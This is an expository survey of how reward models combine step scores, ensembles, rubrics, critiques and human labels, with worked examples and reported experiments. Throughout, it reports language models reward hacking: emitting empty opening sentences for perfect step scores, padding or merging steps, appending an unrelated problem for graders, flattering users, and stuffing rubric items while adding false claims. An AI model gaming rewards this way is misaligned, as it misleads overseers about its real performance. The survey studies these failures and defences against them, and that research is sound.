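Using only the last score makes sense for some reward models but not others. Some process models estimate, at each step, the chance that the solution will reach the right answer, so the last score already takes the earlier steps into account. Others look for the first mistake, and a high score on the last step does not show whether an earlier step was wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) therefore used the last score for Skywork, a process model of the first kind, and the lowest step score for a Qwen model of the second kind.

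In practice, the rule makes little difference to best-of-N selection. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps either as correct or as incorrect, and the four combinations solved between 77.4 and 78.2 percent of the problems, a difference of four problems in 500. Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences among all four rules, with the minimum slightly ahead. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) found the last score marginally better than the product. The differences are probably small because the generators in these tests had not learned to exploit any rule, so their solutions would rarely have contained padding like that in the example.

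### Evidence from other subjects

The advantage of step scores in mathematics does not carry over well to other subjects. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward model on multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law, health and engineering. Two were outcome models and two were process models. One of each type gave only a number, and the other, a generative model, wrote a critique before giving its verdict.

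Among the models that gave only numbers, the process model beat the outcome model on mathematics problems, as in the earlier work. Both generative models did better still, with the outcome model slightly ahead of the process model. Across the 14 fields, the two models that gave only numbers were about equal, the generative process model did worse, and the generative outcome model did best. But it is slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution compared with 0.0005 for the models that give only numbers.

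Lee and colleagues found several reasons why the process models were weak, including the length of solutions. They prove, under assumptions about how errors vary and how strongly they correlate across steps, that a process model's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays below a fixed bound. That bound depends on an assumption about how much an outcome model's errors vary, so the experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. In the experiments, the process models' accuracy fell considerably more than the outcome models' as solutions got longer.

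Poor labels also contributed. A language model had labeled the steps in the 14 fields, and when the researchers deliberately corrupted labels in mathematics, the process model that gave only numbers was very sensitive to the errors. For the generative models, they kept only training critiques that agreed with the labels. A critique of a long solution has to agree with the labels on many steps, so this filter removed most of the long examples from the generative process model's training data. Another way of building the training set might avoid this loss of long examples.

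Process models also fail to recognize when a solver notices a mistake and fixes it. Developers usually train them on the assumption that every step after the first mistake is wrong. In a mathematics benchmark with steps labeled by humans, 15.3 percent of solutions contained an incorrect step but still reached the right answer. Process models judged these solutions especially badly, and larger process models did worse than smaller ones.

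The generative outcome model resembles the single reader who studies every judge's written opinion and then decides. Its verdict is based on all the reasoning, but the model doesn't have to score each step and combine the scores by a fixed rule. So its success is evidence against that way of combining reasoning, not against looking at reasoning at all.

A theorem also casts doubt on the idea that learning from outcomes is inherently much harder than learning from steps. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study a learner trained on recorded attempts at a task. Process supervision gives the learner a reward for every step, while outcome supervision gives it only the total. They prove that outcome supervision requires more data only by a factor polynomial in the number of steps, even though the number of possible chains of steps grows exponentially with their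 length. The result holds if the recorded attempts cover the relevant situations well enough. They suggest that any gap between the two methods in experiments probably comes from the learning algorithms.

In this theorem, however, the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so a bad step always lowers it. An invalid step may leave a final answer unchanged, so the theorem doesn't show that answer checking can replace step labels when an overseer cares whether the reasoning is sound.

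### Right answers reached by invalid steps

In their tests, Lee and colleagues count a solution with a bad step as a success if its answer is right, whether or not the solver corrected the mistake. Many of these solutions should count as failures if the overseer needs sound reasoning as well as a correct answer, as a committee that must explain its decision does.

In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts check solutions to 2,500 college-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and found that 17 percent reached the right answer by a flawed derivation. They also built a harder benchmark to test whether models can detect such flaws. CompassVerifier, a model designed to check answers, judged the final answer correctly 89 percent of the time, but judged the answer and derivation together correctly only 73 percent of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general reasoning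 model from 2025, the two figures were 92 and 89 percent.

Wang and colleagues also used such checks in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. They rewarded one model for every correct answer and another only when the derivation was also sound. The second model scored 7 to 9 percentage points higher on three sets of competition problems. These scores counted only final answers, so checking the reasoning improved even final-answer accuracy, which outcome supervision targets directly.

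In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort invalid solutions with right answers into six types. In one type, an invalid method happens to give the right number, as when a solver cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4. In another, which they call a miracle step, a confused derivation produces the correct expression without justification. Memorization may explain some miracle steps. When the researchers made a model answer without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83 percent of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63 percent for the other types. Stronger models also reached right answers through invalid reasoning. On 32 problems that a small model had solved only this way, 4 of 29 solutions by GPT-5 and 12 of 25 by o4-mini had the same flaw.

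As a remedy, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must establish. A reward model then read the whole solution and scored it from 0 to 10 against the rubric. The researchers trained one small model with these scores and another by checking its final answers, and gave each 1,024 attempts at every problem in a 2024 mathematics competition.

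| Result | Trained on answers | Trained on rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| Problems with at least one right answer and sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Small mistakes that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed derivations.

The comparison does not favour step scoring in general. An existing process reward model had an F1 score of only 0.38 at finding right answers with invalid reasoning, compared with 0.69 for the rubric model. F1 combines the share of flawed solutions that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the reward model and judged whether the final solutions were sound. A human check found no bias in that judging,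 but Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the benefit of the rubrics from that of Gemini's ability.

A research proof may have no final answer to check, so a grader has to judge the reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested an AI agent on 21 proofs that experts had already judged. The agent divides a proof into steps and tries to write out each step in more detail. It records whether each fact it uses comes from the proof itself, an outside theorem or elementary logic, and accepts the proof only if it can verify every step. Sun compared the agent with simpler methods and averaged the results over three runs.

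| Method | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 reads the whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4 reads the whole proof strictly | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4 checks each sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Sun's agent checks each step in detail | 8 | 10 |

The agent caught every invalid proof, but its total of 18 correct verdicts only matched that of plain sentence-by-sentence checking, because it rejected valid proofs that relied on conventions specialists leave unstated. One proof needed the diagonal entries of a matrix to be positive, which specialists assume for matrices of that kind, but the stated conditions also allowed zeros. The agent therefore suits someone for whom accepting an invalid proof is much worse than rejecting a valid one.

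Even the advantage over reading the whole proof is uncertain. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to look for flaws in the whole text. Sun suspects that the model had already learned from online discussions of these problems, which would make its score unreliable. With only 21 proofs, a difference of one or two is also weak evidence.

### Training a model against step scores

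Best-of-N selection picks from existing solutions, whereas reinforcement learning trains the generator to produce solutions that score higher. The generator can therefore learn to exploit any weakness in the reward model or the combining rule. This may lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task the score was meant to measure.

Tiwari and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in the scoring models without any training. Rephrasing a solution hardly changed its score, as it should. But adding a false assumption to the reasoning lowered the score from the Skywork model by only 0.15 on average, compared with 0.78 for the Qwen model. They then trained a small language model on competition problems, using only the process scores as its reward. With Skywork, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of right answers never exceeded 4 percent.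 With Qwen and the minimum rule, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write a single opening sentence that promised to solve the problem but included no mathematics, and so had no mathematical mistakes.

To see what Skywork had rewarded, the researchers had another model rephrase the trained model's solutions without changing their content. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. It had been 0.246 before training, so about 43 percent of the gain depended on style. The other 57 percent remained after rephrasing, but better mathematics can't explain most of it, since nearly all the answers were still wrong.

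The language model in this experiment was probably too weak for the problems, which left it few ways to raise its score honestly. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, had more success with a stronger model. They had a language model check each solution 16 times, then compared two ways of voting on which checks to use for training a process reward model. In one version, they took a majority vote on each step and kept a check that matched all the winning judgments. In the other, they took a majority vote on the final verdict and kept a check that agreed with it. On a test of finding the first mistake in a solution, the reward model trained on step votes scored 67.5 and the one trained on verdict votes scored 66.6. A reward model trained on single checks scored 63.9, so having several checks mattered more than what they voted on.

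A generator trained with the best reward model averaged 47.4 percent on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9 percent for one trained by checking its answers against the correct ones. The reward model judged each step, explained its judgment, and then gave a yes or no for the whole solution. Only this final verdict served as the reward. The explanations were important. On three of the problem sets, the generator scored 41.1 percent when the reward model explained its step judgments, 34.0 percent when it judged steps without explaining, and 33.5 percent when it gave only a final verdict.

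Adding the step judgments directly to the reward caused problems. In one version, the share of steps judged correct made up 40 percent of the reward and the final verdict the rest. The generator learned to divide simple operations into many tiny steps. A problem it had solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39, with basic additions spread over several lines. This training method compares each solution with others to the same problem, so when they all receive the same verdict, only the share of correct steps separates them. Even a small benefit from adding steps can then determine what the generator learns.

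Another rule divided the reward for each step by the number of steps. Generators then put the entire solution into one step, which earned a full point, while each step of a ten-step solution earned a tenth. Rahman and colleagues trace both behaviours to how the rewards were calculated, and generators merged steps when the rule had no penalty based on the number of steps.

Step judgments did help when the researchers reinforced correct steps only in solutions that scored above average for the problem, and discouraged incorrect steps only in those that scored below average. This raised accuracy on the three problem sets to 44.0 percent, but it also made solutions longer and longer unless the researchers penalized extra steps.

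Outcome scores and votes can also be hacked. When the format of solutions was unrestricted, generators learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the reward models graded that one instead. This exploit eventually worked on the outcome model as well as the process models. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding a generator for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers. After about 150 training steps, accuracy collapsed because the generator had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

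### Bad scores and bad combining rules

We can separate failures of the combining rule from failures of the scorer by imagining a perfect scorer, which gives 1 to every valid step and 0 to every invalid one. Any remaining failure must come from the rule or from what the overseer has asked the scorer to judge.

Padding remains a problem under the mean, since a solution with one invalid step in thirty scores 0.97. Dividing by the number of steps still encourages merging steps. A solution that only promises to solve the problem still gets a perfect score under the minimum and the product, because neither rule requires an answer. An overseer can fix this by adding that requirement, as Wang and colleagues did when they rewarded only right answers with sound derivations. A solver who makes a mistake, notices it and starts again still scores 0 under both rules. To avoid this, the overseer needs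 to judge only the steps on which the final answer depends.

A perfect scorer would eliminate other failures. It would not reward style, miss a false assumption or reject a proof over a standard convention. The product would also stop penalizing long, sound solutions, since every factor would be 1. Gadetsky and colleagues provide some evidence that the scorer matters even when the rule stays the same. They trained generators with two process models, using an approximate minimum for both. One process model was trained on human step labels, and one generator's training with it collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. The other was trained on a language model's estimates of where mistakes occur, and the same generator completed its training without signs of hacking. They do not fully know why, and a different generator learned to hack both process models.

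Better training can make a scorer harder to fool. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a process model against a second model that learned to write increasingly subtle wrong steps. Solvers guided by the resulting process model were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than when guided by the strongest rival process model. The researchers did not test whether a generator trained to maximize the process model's scores could fool it.

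An imperfect step scorer is more likely to make a mistake on a long solution because it has more steps to judge. Suppose a scorer flags every invalid step but also flags 2 percent of valid ones, independently of each other. If a single flagged step is enough for rejection, the scorer accepts 82 percent of sound solutions with ten steps, but only 36 percent of those with fifty. Allowing one flagged step raises the latter figure to 74 percent, but the scorer then also accepts 37 percent of fifty-step solutions that contain one invalid step, all of which the stricter rule would reject.

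Judging each step several times can reduce such errors, as it does for a committee voting on premises, provided the judgments don't all make the same mistakes. Rahman and colleagues read 788 steps themselves and compared their judgments with their labels. Single checks agreed with their reading on 76 percent of steps, and majority votes among 16 checks agreed on 89 percent. Even at 89 percent agreement, a solution with fifty steps would contain five or six disputed judgments.

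## Combining reward models, criteria and critiques

Developers can label answers to mathematics problems by comparing them with a known result, but a request for medical advice or a short summary has no answer key. For these requests, developers have people or a capable language model choose between pairs of responses, train reward models on these preferences, and use the scores in reinforcement learning. They usually add a drift penalty, which lowers the reward as the model being trained moves away from its original behaviour.

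Reward hacking is a risk here too. The score keeps rising during training, but the quality of the responses often rises at first and then falls. To detect this, researchers usually grade the responses with a stronger judge that isn't used in training.

### Several reward models

A common defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to do this, which are taking the mean, taking the minimum, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Suppose four reward models correctly give a response 5 points and a faulty fifth model gives it 10. The mean is 6, so training favours this response over one that deserves 5.5. The minimum is 5, the correct score. The variance is 4, and subtracting half of it from the mean leaves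 4, so the third rule steers training away from responses that the models disagree about.

These rules require scores on a common scale, which preference data don't provide. The data fix only the difference between two scores for the same request, so a reward model can add any constant to both without changing its predictions. If one model's scores are all three points too low, taking the minimum will nearly always select that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by training their reward models to keep the two scores in each pair centred on zero.

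Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model supplied the preference labels and scored the results. In one version, the researchers reversed 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

In best-of-N selection, the ensembles did better than single reward models, by up to about 30 percent when labels were clean and up to about 75 percent when they were noisy. Quality never declined under the minimum or the variance penalty, but it did under the mean when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules prevented the decline only when combined with a small drift penalty. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large, which made the responses considerably worse. With noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew only about 20 percent during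 training with the variance penalty, but about 2.5 times with the mean. The language model trained on the mean had apparently learned to exploit whichever reward models overrated its responses.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But the reward models, especially those from different pretraining runs, disagreed about responses from a language model trained to score highly on one of them.

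An ensemble therefore benefits from members with different pretraining. With the largest of these reward models, the summary selected by a single model beat an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time. This rose to 87.3 percent with five models from the same pretraining run and 90 percent with five from different runs. The combining rule made little difference, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules.

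Even the more varied ensembles allowed reward hacking. After training for helpfulness, about half the responses were lists, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer claims to get wrong. Every reward model in the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles represent uncertainty well in borderline cases, but can be confidently wrong about responses unlike any in their training data.

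*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for the mean. If n reward models come independently from the same training procedure, their mean approaches the procedure's average score, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If that average is wrong, the language model still learns to satisfy it.

Their equations also show how training magnifies a shared mistake. Ideal training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), up to a common factor, where r is the response's score and λ is the strength of the drift penalty. If every reward model overrates a response by one point, its odds relative to a correctly scored response are 7.4 times too high when λ is 0.5, and 55 times too high when λ is 0.25.

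In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models from the same starting point and averaged their parameters, rather than their scores, to make one model that takes less compute to run than an ensemble. A language model trained with the averaged model wrote summaries that beat those of a model trained with a single unaveraged reward model 79.4 percent of the time.

In a simplified mathematical model, averaging the scores gives each feature a weight proportional to the share of reward models that learned it. Averaging the parameters makes the weight proportional to the square of that share, so a quirk that one reward model in ten learned gets a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1. A feature that all of them learned keeps its full weight, so averaging parameters suppresses accidental errors but not shared ones.

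### When reward models agree on flattery

People often prefer to hear that they are right, so reward models trained on their preferences can reward flattery. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep a correct answer when a user disagrees. One small model gave in to the user 34.1 percent of the time before reinforcement learning, 67.6 percent after training with one reward model, and 49.8 percent after training with the average of several. Averaging prevented about half of the increase, but the model trained this way also scored lower on helpfulness, at 66.9 compared with 79.2.

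Combining scores may not help. Suppose a user is sure that antibiotics will cure a cold and asks how long to take them. One response congratulates the user on acting early and recommends five days. The other bluntly explains that antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds. Two reward models each give the flattering response 9 out of 10, but one gives the honest response 5 and the other gives it 8.

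The developer could instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge marks whether the response meets each criterion, and the score is the total weight of those it meets. Suppose medical correctness is worth 5 points, answering the question 2, friendliness 2 and clarity 1. If both reward models apply these criteria correctly, the flattering response loses 5 points for correctness and the honest one loses 2 for friendliness.

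| Combining rule | Flattering response | Honest response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9 | 6.5 |
| Minimum | 9 | 5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 9 | 5.4 |
| Rubric | 5 | 8 |

The cautious rules increase the flattering response's lead from 2.5 points under the mean to 4 under the minimum and 3.6 under the variance penalty, because the reward models' scores differ only for the honest response. A third reward model that doesn't favor flattery might give the flattering response 2 and the honest response 8. The honest response would then win narrowly under the mean, by 7 to 6.7, and clearly under the minimum, by 5 to 2.

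The rubric works if the reward models can detect the medical error but a pleasant tone outweighs it in their single scores. If both models classify the claim that antibiotics cure colds as true, they will mark the flattering response correct and give it 10. The weights also matter, because a weighted sum allows friendliness to make up for a dangerous mistake. With 2 points for correctness, 3 for answering the question, 3 for friendliness and 2 for clarity, the flattering response wins 8 to 7. The developer can prevent this by giving no points to an incorrect response, much as the court rejects a claim if either premise fails.

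A reward model's internal activity may also contain useful information that its score doesn't convey. Beigi and colleagues trained a second program, called an auditor, to use this activity to distinguish good responses from exploitative ones. On 500 high-scoring responses of each kind, the auditor gave the good ones an average 89 percent probability of being genuine and the exploitative ones 21 percent. When the researchers reduced the reward for suspicious responses, the language model gave in to users only 36.4 percent of the time and remained almost as helpful as before, at 78.6. *HARVE* (2026) describes a simpler method, which makes the reward model's final scoring layer less sensitive to features associated with reward hacking. Neither method relies on disagreement between reward models, as an ensemble does.

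### How rubrics fail

A rubric can fail because the judge marks criteria wrongly or because the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied these failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a language model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) supplied the reward, and three leading models from different companies checked the judge's marks.

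At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met were rejected by all three checkers. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in similar numbers. They accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, such as naming a drug but not the dose. They inferred claims that the response never made. They also accepted statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the specific point required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Pooling marks from several judges may therefore leave many of these mistakes in place, although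 dividing a criterion into its parts could prevent the first kind.

Better marking didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three checkers to compare responses from the original model and the one trained on medical questions with the stronger judge. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they didn't. In this case, an overall verdict revealed a problem that a sum of separate judgments had hidden. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

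The weights probably explain the decline. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify a claim, or that penalize unwanted content, carried only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, adding about 13 points to a score out of 100. The model had met 51.6 percent of the other criteria at the start, so failing all of them would have lowered the score by only about 4 points. Responses became longer and contained more false claims. These results are correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether different weights would have prevented the decline.

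Giving a neglected criterion more weight may not improve performance on it. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained language models to write formal descriptions of processes, and scored them on syntax and two other qualities. Giving syntax 60 percent of the weight lowered one model's syntax score from 0.926 to 0.662, as the model settled into a narrow set of mostly invalid outputs. Another model responded partly as intended.

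Other researchers change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes any one rubric harder to exploit but cannot add a criterion that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the language model's mistakes to revise and reweight criteria during training.

Explicit criteria can be harder to exploit than a single learned score. *AutoRule* (2025) based part of the reward on rules that a language model extracted from written reasoning about preferences. The trained model continued to perform well after two comparison models began to decline, although a third comparison model also held up. The test used only 128 requests and doesn't show that the rules would withstand longer training.

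### Critiques before scores

Some reward models write a critique before they give a score. In *CE-RM*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) trained one that works in two stages. It first writes criteria after seeing only the user's request. Then it reads a response, discusses and scores it on each criterion, writes an overall analysis and gives a final score from 0 to 10. It can adjust this score for a quality the criteria don't cover, which partly makes up for the omission.

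Writing the criteria before seeing any response means that every response is judged by the same ones. Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters by asking a large language model to score responses in three ways.

| Method | Two responses per request | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without stated criteria | 90.0% | 76.7% | 79.8% |
| Write new criteria for each response | 90.3% | 78.8% | 81.5% |
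| Write one set of criteria for all responses | 90.6% | 79.8% | 83.0% |

The columns come from different tests, so scores can only be compared within a column. Shared criteria gave the best results in all three columns, and their advantage over scoring without stated criteria was largest with six responses.

Hu and colleagues also found that varying the criteria helped when they trained their own reward model. The model averaged 77.4 percent on five tests when trained with four sets of criteria and two critiques of each response per set. It averaged 74.4 percent with two sets and four critiques per set, although the amount of generated text was similar.

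Averaging the scores from two complete evaluations raised the result from 77.4 to 79.2 percent, and averaging four raised it to 80.2 percent. Averaging helps less if the evaluations share a bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a judge's score as the response's true quality plus the judge's biases and random noise. Repeated sampling averages out the noise, but a judge that overrates long or flattering responses will probably do so in every sample.

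Averaging these scores combines the verdicts and discards the written reasoning behind them. Suppose there are four critiques of the flattering advice about antibiotics. One includes the objection that colds are viral and gives the response a 2, while the other three lack this objection and give it an 8. The first critique lowers the average from 8 to 6.5, just as it would if its low score were a random mistake. A reader with all four critiques could check the claim about viruses and decide that it outweighs everything else.

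An overseer could also average the scores for each criterion and then add the averages, which resembles the premise-based procedure. If the total is a fixed weighted sum, this gives the same result as averaging the totals, because the order of adding and averaging doesn't matter. The two procedures can disagree only if some step isn't a plain sum or average, such as a majority vote or a rule that an incorrect response scores zero. For example, suppose each judge in the contract case gives the claim one point for each premise the judge accepts, so the totals are 2, 1 and 1. The claim averages 1.33 points out of 2 under either procedure. A majority vote on each premise gives it the full 2 points, although only one judge accepts both premises.

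## Combining human labels or human reasons

People who label training data for reward models often disagree about which of two responses is better or whether a response is safe. A developer who collects several labels for each response can train on the majority label, but a majority vote gives a careless labeler as much influence as a careful one.

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a more discriminating method. They wanted to estimate patients' true answers from the answers on record, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Their model alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating each labeler's error rates. In the version that *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes, a program uses the current error rates to find the most probable label for each item, then uses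 those labels to re-estimate the error rates. The developer can start from the majority labels and repeat both steps until the labels and error rates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label six responses as safe or unsafe. Cal has misread the instructions and swaps the two labels. Ben makes one mistake, labeling response 6 safe when it is unsafe.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Cal | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
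| 1 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 2 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| 5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe |
| 6 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

The full model gives each labeler a separate error rate for each true label, but one accuracy per person is enough here. Ana matches the majority on five responses, Ben on six and Cal on one. We add one right and one wrong answer to each tally, so that no one gets a perfect score from only six labels. The resulting accuracies are 75 percent for Ana, 87.5 percent for Ben and 25 percent for Cal.

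If response 6 is unsafe, Ana is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability 0.75 × 0.125 × 0.75 = 0.070. If it is safe, Ana is wrong and the others are right, which has probability 0.25 × 0.875 × 0.25 = 0.055. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the response is unsafe with probability 56 percent, so the model labels it unsafe, against the majority. The new label then changes the accuracies for the second round.

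| | Ana's accuracy | Ben's accuracy | Cal's accuracy | Chance that response 6 is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 75% | 87.5% | 25% | 56% |
| Round 2 | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 94% |

No label changes after this, so the procedure stops. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) points out that the fitted model is a weighted voting rule. Ana's vote counts most, Cal's counts against whichever label he gives, and someone who guessed at random would have no influence. The method still aggregates verdicts, since it doesn't use anyone's reasons for choosing a label.

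### When unreliable labelers agree

The calculation multiplies the labelers' probabilities together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the true label. If most labelers had swapped the labels as Cal did, the model would output the swapped labels and estimate that Ana is almost always wrong.

Even a minority can make it give a wrong label. Suppose five people label six responses. Dan and Eve label the first five correctly but both get the sixth wrong. The other three get the sixth right, but each mislabels two of the first five, and no more than two people are wrong on any one response. A majority vote gets all six labels right.

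In the first round, the model estimates that Dan and Eve are each 75 percent accurate and everyone else is 62.5 percent accurate. Two votes at 75 percent outweigh three at 62.5 percent, so the model switches the sixth response to the wrong label, with 66 percent confidence. In the second round, the estimates rise to 87.5 percent for Dan and Eve and fall to 50 percent for the others, and confidence in the wrong label reaches 98 percent. The result is the same whether Dan and Eve conspired or had read the same misleading article.

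Known answers can anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started from 400 human labels when it applied the method to two language models. But labelers who recognize the test items can answer those correctly and lie about the rest.

### Asking workers for their reasons

Reasons may help when most labelers are wrong, because one good argument can persuade the others. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. Under the rules, holding national office in a country was enough, but working somewhere was not. One sentence mentioned Bush and his secretary of state without giving Bush's job. A worker argued that Bush must be a national official because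 he had a secretary of state. Other workers could check this argument against the rules.

Each worker first answered alone. If nobody had yet defended that answer, the worker wrote a justification. If someone had defended the opposite answer, the worker read the argument and could switch. Each task paid 5 cents, with bonuses for good arguments and for answering correctly after reconsidering. After workers had shared their reasons, the researchers combined the final answers using Dawid and Skene's approach.

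This produced 84 percent accuracy on 20 hard sentences, with a budget of up to $1.20 each. On the same budget, Dawid and Skene's approach reached 64 percent with workers who only gave answers, and majority voting reached 58 percent. Those two methods stopped improving after three or four workers because the majority was still wrong.

Much of the advantage depended on choosing the right workers. In an early version, almost as many people gave up right answers after reading bad arguments as gave up wrong answers after reading good ones. Drapeau and colleagues therefore kept only workers whose own justifications usually scored above the median for complexity on a readability formula. Without this filter, at 30 cents a sentence, the system only matched plain answers. Persuasiveness was also a poor guide to truth. The researchers' arguments changed 46 percent of answers and the workers' changed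 20 percent, but the researchers' arguments were not significantly more likely to move people to the right answer. The test used sentences that earlier workers had labeled badly, so the benefit for ordinary labels is probably smaller.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single written argument with a live chat between two workers who disagreed, and compared the two methods on similar sentences.

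| | One written argument | Live discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in workers' average accuracy | 6.8 points | 16.7 points |
| Worker time per task | 14 seconds | 225 seconds |
| Payment per task | $0.05 | $0.50 |

The researchers attributed 79 percent of the answer changes in these chats to a convincing argument and 18 percent to workers learning something about the rules. In a word puzzle with seven to ten possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.8 percent. That test had only 12 workers and seven puzzles, and it did not compare discussion with a rival method.

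One discussion costs as much as ten plain labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be better to collect more labels for ordinary training data and tolerate the noise, and to save discussion for difficult test sets and high-stakes decisions.

### Labels for separate attributes

A developer can collect part of the reasoning more cheaply by asking people to label each attribute, such as accuracy and safety. The overall label may then depend, as in the contract case, on whether the developer counts votes on each attribute or on the response as a whole.

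*How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (Bonnefon, 2007) asked 1,092 people whether a committee of seven considering an employee for a job should vote on each requirement separately or on the whole profile. The job required someone young and trilingual. Four members thought the employee was young and four thought the employee was trilingual, but only two thought both, so the employee would pass the separate votes and fail the single vote. Depending on the version, between 35 and 52 percent preferred separate votes. People found a vote on the whole profile simpler, which made it more attractive. They were also lenient, favoring separate votes more when the job was coveted than when nobody wanted it.

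Wording also affects which rule people favor. In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) showed 260 people the same pattern of votes twice. When the question was whether an employee was "competent and motivated", 61 percent gave the answer that follows from separate votes, compared with 45 percent when it was whether the employee was "incompetent and unmotivated". People might likewise favor different rules depending on whether a form asks if a response is harmless or if it is harmful. Neither experiment measured which procedure is more accurate.

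### Poisoned, copied and AI-written labels

An attacker can corrupt labels to steer the model that learns from them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies attacks that reverse labels when a language model is trained directly on people's choices between responses, without a separate reward model. The paper's defence calculates how much reversing each label would affect training, which in the paper's setting depends only on how different the two responses are. If the developer expects at most K reversed labels, the defence discards the K pairs with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify which labels were reversed.

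If N is the original number of pairs and s is the largest effect among those that remain, K reversed labels can shift the average training update by at most Ks/(N − K), or about 0.021 with 1,000 pairs, K = 50 and s = 0.4. But discarding genuine pairs also shifts the update, so the paper's formula for the worst total shift includes the combined effect of the discarded pairs, divided by N. That amount alone equals the largest shift K reversed labels could cause with no defence, so the guarantee limits the damage but doesn't prove that the defence reduces it.

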